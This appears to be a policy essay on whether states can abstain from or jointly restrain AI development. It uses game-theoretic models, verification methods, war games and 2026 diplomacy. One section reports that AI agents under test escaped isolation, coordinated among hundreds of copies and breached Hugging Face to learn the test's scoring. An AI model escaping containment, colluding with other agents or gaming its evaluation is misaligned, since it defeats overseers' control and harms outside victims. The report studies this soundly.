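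Adaptationism can explain fairly easily why Europe has largely refused to grow GM crops. GM maize offers no military advantage, farming makes up less than 2 per cent of the EU's economy, and subsidies and tariffs protect farmers from much of the competition. Europe also gets some of the benefits of GM crops by importing large amounts of GM soya to feed its livestock.

Some of the pressure remains. In 2023 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for many gene-edited plants, partly because it feared that European plant breeders would fall behind. Still, two rich economies that trade heavily with each other have kept different rules for about 30 years. The difference has also affected other countries. When Zambia refused GM food aid during a hunger crisis in 2002, one of its concerns was that GM maize might harm its exports to Europe.

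AI is harder for a country to refuse than GM crops because it has obvious military uses and could affect most of the economy instead of one small sector. The comparison works best for civilian uses, such as AI tutors or facial recognition in shops, that a country can reject without weakening its army or losing much income.

### Guns and industry in Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades armies were using thousands of the guns in the country's civil wars. The Tokugawa family won those wars around 1600 and ruled for more than 250 years. Its government put gunsmiths under official control. In the 1630s it banned Japanese people from travelling abroad, and it soon limited European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki.

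In a popular version of the story, which Noel Perrin told in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, the Japanese rejected firearms and went back to the sword. Historians dispute several parts of it:

- Japan didn't give up guns. Lords kept stocks of them, and many villagers used them to hunt or to scare animals away from crops. What mostly stopped was the mass use of guns in war and the effort to improve them.
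- Japan wasn't closed. It traded with China as well as the Dutch and had diplomatic relations with Korea. Ronald Toby and other historians therefore reject the old picture of a sealed country.
- Guns may not have been what transformed Japan in the first place. Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, argues that stronger government was the main force behind the military changes of the period. De Re Militari's *Firearms*, a review of Kenneth Chase's global history of guns, similarly faults Chase for paying too little attention to politics.

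Peace probably explains this better than a love of swords does. Hoffman argues in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* that the existence of competition alone can't explain why Europeans developed gunpowder weapons further than anyone else. He models military competition as a tournament in which rulers spend money to win a prize.

In a simple contest of this kind, two rulers compete for a prize worth P, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total military spending. If their costs are the same, each does best by spending P/4. For a prize of 100, each spends 25, and a ruler who spends nothing while the other spends something is sure to lose. But each ruler wins only half the time, so the expected gain is 50 minus the 25 spent, or P/4. If taking part also has a fixed cost greater than that, a ruler is better off staying out. Once the Tokugawa had unified Japan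 and no foreign power was threatening to invade, they had little left to win by improving guns.

That changed in the nineteenth century. Britain's victory over China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842 alarmed Japanese officials. The domain of Saga was building furnaces to cast iron cannon by 1850, three years before the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Japan signed treaties that limited its control over its tariffs, and Western ships bombarded two of its strongest domains in the 1860s. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the new government introduced conscription, built railways and imported machinery. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

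Money problems and powerful domestic enemies also weakened the old government, and might have brought it down even without outside pressure. But a new government that felt safe would have had much less reason to industrialise so fast. Japan's experience is therefore good evidence for adaptationism, though the theory explains little about the two centuries before. Japan also stayed different in many ways. It copied foreign armies and factories while making its emperor more central to politics, which fits the claim that societies converge mainly where they compete.

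### Who can afford to abstain

The two histories suggest four conditions that help a state or community do without a technology:

- The military cost is low, because the technology adds little to what a likely enemy could do.
- A protector will defend the abstainer.
- The loss of income is tolerable to the people who have to bear it.
- The abstainer controls its borders well enough to keep the technology out, or at least to keep it from undermining the refusal.

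A community needs only one of the first two conditions, because it needs a protector only if abstaining makes it vulnerable. It needs the other two in either case, although how much control it needs depends on what it is trying to avoid. Europe met all four conditions for abstaining from growing GM crops. Tokugawa Japan, which had no protector, met enough of them until foreign warships made abstaining dangerous.

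| | Small religious community | Rich middle power | Great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military cost | Yes, it has no army | For civilian uses | Only if AI proves militarily minor |
| Protector | The state it lives in | Usually an ally | None |
| Tolerable loss of income | Yes, if members accept a plainer life | For some time | Perhaps, but its army would suffer too |
| Control of borders | Over members' habits | Partial | Partial |

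The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, show how a small community can limit its use of technology. Local congregations decide which technologies to accept, and many forbid cars and electricity from the grid. Members earn money by selling food and furniture to outsiders. The United States defends them, and its courts have allowed them to end formal schooling early. They could probably refuse chatbots too.

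But they couldn't avoid AI's effects. Automated factories might undercut their furniture, a data centre might raise the price of their land, and their hospital would use AI whether they liked it or not. They also depend on the tolerance of a much larger society. If the state made an AI system the only way to pay taxes or see a doctor, they would need an exemption.

A rich middle power such as Denmark could refuse AI in some areas and use it in others. It could keep AI out of primary schools or courts without weakening its defence much, and it is wealthy enough to give up some growth. Refusing AI in cyberdefence would be much riskier. Its allies might make up for the weakness, but they would probably want something in return, perhaps including that Denmark use their AI systems. Restrictions would also be hard to enforce, because Danes can download an open-weight model at home and Danish companies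 can move work abroad. A complete ban would also drive away some of the people whose taxes make abstaining affordable.

For the United States or China, the military condition matters most. Neither has a protector, and each expects the other to use any capability it gives up. Nuclear weapons offer some protection, but only if AI can't disable them, so the decision depends on which doctrine a leader believes. A leader who accepts the replacement doctrine might decide that the risk of slowing down is acceptable. Under the dominance doctrine, a leader would consider stopping only if the rival stopped too and there was a reliable way to check.

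## Whether rival states would keep an agreement

If the United States and China both promised to slow AI development, each would have to decide whether to keep its promise without being sure what the other would do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which beliefs would make keeping the promise sensible, but it can't predict what either country would decide.

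### A game between two states

Suppose two states each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. The payoffs here are invented.

| What the states do | Payoffs with no shared catastrophe | Payoffs with an expected catastrophe loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 0 each |

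With no shared catastrophe, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice for each. If the rival restrains, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained.

The last column covers the case in which racing by either state might cause a disaster that hurts both. An expected loss of 2 could mean a 10 per cent chance of losing 20. Racing against a restrained rival now yields only 2, so restraint is better. But if the rival is racing, a state that holds back still faces the danger and also falls behind. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag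 together but will each chase a rabbit if they doubt the others.

Let *p* be the probability, in one state's judgement, that its rival will restrain.

- Restraining pays 3p − 1(1 − p) = 4p − 1.
- Racing pays 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p.

Holding back is better when 4p − 1 > 2p, or p > ½. So a state will hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

If the expected loss is L instead of 2, the same steps give p > 1/L, where p is the chance that the rival will hold back. With a loss of 4, any chance above 25 per cent is enough to make restraint worth trying. With a loss of 1 or less, no amount of trust is enough. The outcome therefore depends on how dangerous a government believes racing is for everyone and how likely it believes the rival is to hold back. Verification matters mainly because it gives a government reason to believe that the rival will hold back.

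An agreement would not hold if only one government were frightened. If Beijing put the loss at 4 and Washington put it at ½, Washington would race whatever Beijing did. If Beijing understood this, it would race as well.

The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer added an expected loss of more than 1, a state would do better to show restraint even if its rival raced.

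### How much danger is enough

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find the same two games in a more general model. Being first to AGI is worth A and being second is worth B. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the cautious one wins with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from ½ to 1 − x, for an expected gain of (½ − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the shared loss from a risky AGI, and in a coordination game if it is smaller.

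For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is ¼, the gain from racing is 2, so any shared loss above 2 makes restraint stable. Governments could also make restraint stable by credibly promising to share the benefits, without changing anyone's mind about catastrophe. If that promise raised B from 2 to 6, the gain from racing would fall to 1.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that exactly one country builds AGI, that both countries have the same payoffs, and that they agree on what those payoffs are. It also assumes that the shared loss is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and that both suffer it even if the cautious country finishes first. As Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, different perceptions of the danger would change the countries' choices.

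Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the danger is already large enough for restraint to be stable. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they call the race a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to risk great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

The commentator Hunter Ash disagrees. He argues that a country can keep nuclear weapons in reserve and retaliate if attacked, but a country that has held back on AGI has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds a working system. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. A forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, replies that the threshold depends on how bad doom is. Suppose winning is worth W, losing is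 worth −W, and a catastrophe is worth −D to both sides. If the chance of catastrophe is q, the expected value of building alone is (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q > W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10 per cent makes the expected value negative.

That is enough to make an agreement stable, but not to make it likely. With those payoffs and a risk of 11 per cent, a state would need to be about 90 per cent sure that its rival would hold back for restraint to be the better choice. At a risk of 20 per cent, it would need to be only about 44 per cent sure. So when the risk is just above the post's threshold, Ash's worry about a secret project is still serious.

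### When the choice comes up again

States decide again each year whether to keep an agreement. In many repeated games, cooperation is easier because players can punish cheating later. AGI may remove that option, because the first state to get it could leave the other no chance to respond. Abraham and colleagues therefore include a chance in each round that AGI arrives. Until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns from their AI.

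In the version where each country sticks to one strategy, the model multiplies the net temptation to race by r/(1 − r), where r is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, and compares the result with the benefits of caution before AGI arrives. The multiplier is one-ninth when r is 10 per cent and 1 when r is 50 per cent, so the same temptation counts nine times as much when AGI seems close. An agreement that both sides find easy to keep while AGI is distant could therefore collapse when a developer announces that it has nearly built AGI.

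Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about the effect of repeated rounds. His models, also for RAND, have two actors, the United States and China. In a single round, both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of AGI to others.

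Abraham and colleagues find that repeated interaction can support restraint if caution brings enough benefit in the meantime, while Root finds that it makes competition worse. Repeated interaction alone is therefore a poor guide to whether rivals would keep an agreement. In both sets of models, though, a shared danger makes cooperation more feasible. Both also treat each country as a single player, so they don't account for the possibility that an American president who wanted to keep an agreement would lose the next election.

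### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) suggests that knowing more about each other may not make rivals safer. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

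Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when leaders have no information about skill. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay in front. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. A leader who doesn't know how close the rival is has no particular lead to protect. But in the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters less, full information is safer than knowing only one's own skill.

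The model assumes that teams can always gain speed by giving up safety, and that they can't make binding agreements. It covers only information about capability, and gives no reason to think it would be harmful for an inspector to report that a rival is keeping its promise. In practice, though, an inspection could reveal both compliance and capability. A report that China has two million chips would show whether it is within an agreed limit and how close it is to catching up. If the model is right, inspectors should report whether each side is keeping the limit and as little else as possible.

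### Whether faster development could be stabilising

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether faster AGI development makes conflict more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives. Governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are, so they may assume the worst and even strike first. Faster development would shorten this period, provided rivals could watch each other's progress. AGI might then make crises safer by helping leaders forecast how an adversary would react to actions such as sanctions or a blockade.

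Her argument depends on governments being able to see roughly how large their rivals' training runs are and how well the resulting models perform. She expects AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which leaves a long period of uncertainty that could be shortened. She accepts that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secret.

Most of the benefit seems to come from openness rather than speed. A government in a hurry has less time to negotiate access and more reason to hide what it has. Kreps compares the period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But these crises all happened after the first atomic bombs were built, so the arrival of a technology doesn't necessarily end the uncertainty about it.

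Miles Brundage, in the same collection, considers speed itself dangerous. Companies that once delayed releasing models for many months now often give outside testers days or weeks, and he attributes this partly to competition.

Disclosing a rival's progress might reduce the risk of a war that begins with a misjudgement, which worries Kreps, but increase the risk of an accident caused by haste, which worries Armstrong and colleagues. Governments that want openness for Kreps's reasons would therefore be wise to agree on safety rules at the same time.

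### What inspectors could check

Reliable checks can make an agreement stable even between governments that don't fear a catastrophe. In the first version of the two-state game, suppose that a state catches a cheating rival with probability d, early enough to start racing too. A cheat then gets 2 if caught and 4 if not, for an average of 4 − 2d. When d is above one half, this is less than the 3 it would get from restraint. A state would still need some trust in its rival, but with d at 0.8 it would restrain itself if it thought its rival was more than 25 per cent likely to do the same. The checks only help if they catch cheating before the rival has won.

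*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers trained their declared models as they claim, that those models meet the rules, that known data centres aren't doing undeclared work, and that nobody is hiding other data centres.

New chips are probably the easiest thing for inspectors to count. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the supply chain has bottlenecks besides ASML, since just three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

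Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 per cent in specific buildings. It looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly because their cooling equipment is visible from above. Ten megawatts is enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

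Once inspectors have located a data centre, they still need to know what it is being used for. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. A data centre that draws more power than its declared work requires is probably doing undeclared work. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result.

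*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check a data centre's declared work without looking inside its chips. A recorder would turn all traffic entering and leaving the data centre into timestamped digital fingerprints, and the operator would later have to show that the declared work matched the fingerprints.

These methods were not ready in 2025. Baker and colleagues expected that operators could bypass the devices on and around chips until researchers had made substantial progress. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and spying need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat.

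Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident, largely because they allow for a cruder remedy, which is to have a monitored data centre switched off if inspectors can't establish what it is doing. This would probably work technically, and better instruments would mainly let more permitted work continue. But they leave out politics, and it is hard to imagine an American president letting foreign inspectors switch off a data centre that banks and hospitals rely on.

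Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps, see a related obstacle. Inspectors would have to examine a country's commercial and military secrets to tell civilian AI from military AI. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to set standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable.

### What they would probably miss

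Small hidden sites are a weak point in verification, and they matter more as training needs less computing power. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about four years to finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the computing power needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years the same site could do it in about eight weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of known data centres does.

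Good chip tracking would help, because inspectors would then have to search only for chips hidden before the agreement began. However, Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider ordinary gaming chips. Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an agreement might have to ban research into how to do this.

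Research on algorithms is even harder to monitor. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to improve on the most advanced models eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

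Scher lists 28 measures that could help, including AI systems that review developers' code, resident auditors and sting operations. Some have precedents. The US financial regulator offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that a member can't refuse, although no member has requested one.

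Governments could also monitor researchers, for example by interviewing them. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter at the frontier, and guesses that a ban would cut their total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, a figure he calls speculative. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has helped draft a proposed halt, so he has a stake in showing that a ban could work. This monitoring would become less useful if AI systems took over most of the research, because governments can't easily find every copy of a program.

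The use of finished models may be hardest to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on large training runs because researchers don't understand AI's dangers well enough to define a dangerous system directly. But a limit on training doesn't restrict models that already exist, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors might notice a company serving a banned model to millions of people, but they probably wouldn't notice a military unit using a copy to plan cyberattacks.

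An agreement on large training runs therefore looks much easier to verify than one on research or military use.

### What players do in war games

No two rivals have yet had to keep an agreement of this kind, so researchers have used role-playing exercises to study the choice. Predd and colleagues report on six runs of "Two Moonshots", one of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Players advising the American president learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and later that an American company claims to have achieved AGI and wants government support.

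Players who worried most about falling behind recommended slowing China down or speeding up American work. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. This fits the two-state game, in which the expected loss from catastrophe determines whether restraint can make sense. But the players advised only one side, so they didn't have to negotiate with a Chinese team or find out whether it would keep its word.

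In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race, rival teams play governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Teams made agreements to slow down and focus on safety, but they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events.

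Even so, good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. The organisers came to think that an agreement often had to guarantee each state would keep its independence and values. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, such a guarantee would make coming second less bad and so reduce the gain from racing.

These games are weak evidence about what governments would do. The findings from Intelligence Rising rest on patterns its three lead facilitators recalled in structured interviews. The organisers designed the game partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, and its rules assume a race towards extremely powerful AI. Games averaged four to five hours, and players who break promises have no voters or army to answer to. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties, so their portrayals of Chinese leaders deserve some scepticism.

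RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations, but even that many games can repeat the same mistaken assumption. A more useful experiment would randomly assign teams to games with good, poor or no inspections, keep everything else the same, and count how often teams cheated. Including former officials from both countries would make the results more believable, though they still wouldn't show how a leader whose country was actually ahead in AI would act.

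## Whether AI accidents bring states together: the record of 2026

In July 2026 many governments had to decide how to respond to the same real accident, unlike players in a war game, who know that nothing has really gone wrong. Hopes for common governance often depend on such a shock. In RAND's "The Corked Bottle", an accident frightens the United States and China into a treaty. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council is gloomier in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, where he expects deadly mistakes with military AI to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

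### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, as it recounts in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) adds that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

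The UN's scientific panel on AI said the breach had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). But the direct victim was a single company, whereas RAND's scenario assumes damage to critical infrastructure. How governments responded to this serious scare may therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond to a catastrophe.

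### What governments and companies did

The main responses are listed here in order.

| Response | What is binding | What is only announced | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU requests for information | Companies must answer a formal request under the AI Act | Any change in how developers test models | Governments outside the EU |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Nothing | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, perhaps a UN body | The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Britain, among others |
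| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Nothing beyond a political promise | Warnings about incidents, talks on risks and testing | Every other country |
| White House accord | Nothing in law | Internal monitoring, outside auditors, board oversight | Foreign governments and developers |
| Shenzhen understanding | Nothing | "Guardrails", and humans in military decisions | Every other country |

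Only the European requests were backed by law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer of general-purpose models to hand over documents, and can fine one that refuses or gives misleading answers. Its power to impose these fines took effect on 2 August, about three weeks after the breach. But the Act exempts most testing that a developer does before it puts a model on the market. If the July agents ran on models that weren't yet on sale, OpenAI could argue that the test itself fell outside the law.

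The Call has the clearest link to the accident. Its backers cited the breach as one of several cases in which AI had got around its tests. But neither country with leading frontier developers joined, so the backers could do little about the next accident except ask others to act.

Alliances don't explain which states backed the Call. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates backed it and later signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States. Britain, India, Japan and South Korea also signed the declaration but had not backed the Call. The Tribune suggests that India's government wanted to keep its options open. India has long argued that AI rules must not make permanent the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't.

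At the UN Security Council in September, the heads of two American AI companies sounded more worried than their government. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that people could lose control of their future. The US president's science adviser rejected centralised international control in the same chamber.

A few days later, President Trump presented a voluntary accord with technology chiefs. Companies promised to monitor their models internally, have a team verify the monitoring, hire outside auditors and give independent board members oversight. The Indian Express reports that Trump called these pledges "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

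The accord and the Call overlap more than the quarrel at the Security Council suggests. Both endorse outside checks on a company's safety work. They differ on whether anyone should be able to force a company to accept those checks, and whether foreigners should have a say in them. The accident may have helped spread the idea that developers can't be the only judges of their own tests, without bringing governments any closer to agreeing on who else should judge.

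### Whether the accident produced the US-China channel

At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American text has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

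The United States and China planned their dialogue on AI before the July accident, although news of it broke on 21 July (Asia Times, 2026), the day after OpenAI's finding. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the following week China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Biden.

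Chinese commentators offered another explanation, that Washington feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. This account flatters China, but a government can want talks for reasons unrelated to safety.

The accident is a more plausible cause of the incident channel, which the governments announced only in September. Even for the channel, the evidence is mostly timing.

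Oddly, China's commerce ministry places the dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had already held a first session by late September (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). This arrangement gives the dialogue senior leadership and regular meetings, but it also exposes it to disputes over tariffs and chips. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military talks and suspended climate talks, although climate change had nothing to do with the dispute.

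Neither text defines an incident. The Tribune compares the channel with the Cold War hotline and points out that both sides then understood what a nuclear incident looked like. With AI, the two governments would have to agree in advance on how to treat some unclear cases. For example, if a Chinese model escaped from a test but reached only Chinese computers, Beijing might not think it had to warn Washington.

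They would also have to decide how early to call. In July, OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended. A government that waited until it knew the cause would have said nothing during that week, when a victim abroad might have suspected a foreign army. A useful rule would require a warning before the cause was known, and governments may be reluctant to admit to a rival that they do not yet know what happened.

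Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). By 10 November, American aims were slightly more ambitious. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would fall well short of a common rule, but if it led the two governments to test models in similar ways, they would find it easier to agree on a threshold later.

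### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The accounts of what they agreed about AI differ in important ways:

- In the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's risks and to keep it under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions.
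- Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).
- The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application.
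- Bessent, also speaking on 20 November, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The military understanding is potentially the most important of these, but the only evidence for it is one official's description. VOA notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Xi's remark about human control doesn't confirm it either, because he had said much the same at the White House in September.

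Bessent's description also contains two different rules. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". An air defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Compliance with the first rule would be hard to verify, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation within two seconds is technically involved in the decision.

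An earlier promise was narrower but firmer, and no AI accident had prompted it. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

On the same day, the leaders issued a joint declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) lists its four points, which cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risks, but not AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

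Still, Trump's language had changed since September. The July breach is probably not the main reason, since he had known about it for two months when he said he wanted to leave AI alone. KJZZ links the announcement to a growing number of technology outages in the United States, after which Trump replaced the White House's cyber director. His party had also just lost elections in which the public showed its unease about AI. Repeated domestic problems may influence a president more than a single dramatic accident does.

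So far only his language has changed. His government tightened its chip rules three days before he met Xi, and on the day of the meeting he told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The next opportunity was the G20 summit, scheduled for 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Gândul's *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami* (2026) reported on the preparations on 2 December. Trump and Xi were due to meet there for the fourth time that year, and AsiaOne expected them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.

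The summit seemed a poor place to bring in other countries. According to sources cited by Patrick (2026) in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, the American hosts had cut back its agenda and saw it as a backdrop for the two leaders. The Insider's *Трамп исключил глав МВФ и Всемирного банка из числа участников саммита G20* (2026) reports that the hosts also left out the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who normally attend. A joint text that defined the guardrails would be a real advance on Shenzhen, even if only two countries signed it.

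### Chernobyl

The explosion at the Soviet nuclear power station at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. Moscow admitted the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, states adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, one on notifying other countries of an accident and the other on helping a country after an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union signed both that day. The duty to notify covers reactor accidents, but each government can decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

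Countries drew opposite conclusions about nuclear power itself after Chernobyl. Italians voted against it in referendums in November 1987, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. France kept building, and by the 1990s it got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. Both countries knew roughly the same facts about the accident, but in 1986 reactors supplied less than 5 per cent of Italy's electricity and about 70 per cent of France's. An accident can make governments reconsider a technology, but they still take into account how much they already depend on it. On that reasoning, the countries with the largest AI industries would be the least likely to give much up after an AI accident.

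A convention on reactor safety followed eight years later, in 1994. It relies on governments reviewing one another's reports instead of on penalties.

However, common policy came quickly where an institution already had the power to make it. Within five weeks of the Chernobyl explosion, the European Community had set shared limits on radioactivity in imported food. The EU was in a similar position in 2026 because it could use a law it had passed before the AI accident. No body that includes both the United States and China has comparable powers over AI.

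### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Messages between their leaders could take many hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line.

Less than seven weeks later, on 5 August, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty shows that rivals can agree to more than talks. Within ten months of the crisis, the two sides that had most to fear from each other had accepted a real limit on their weapons programmes.

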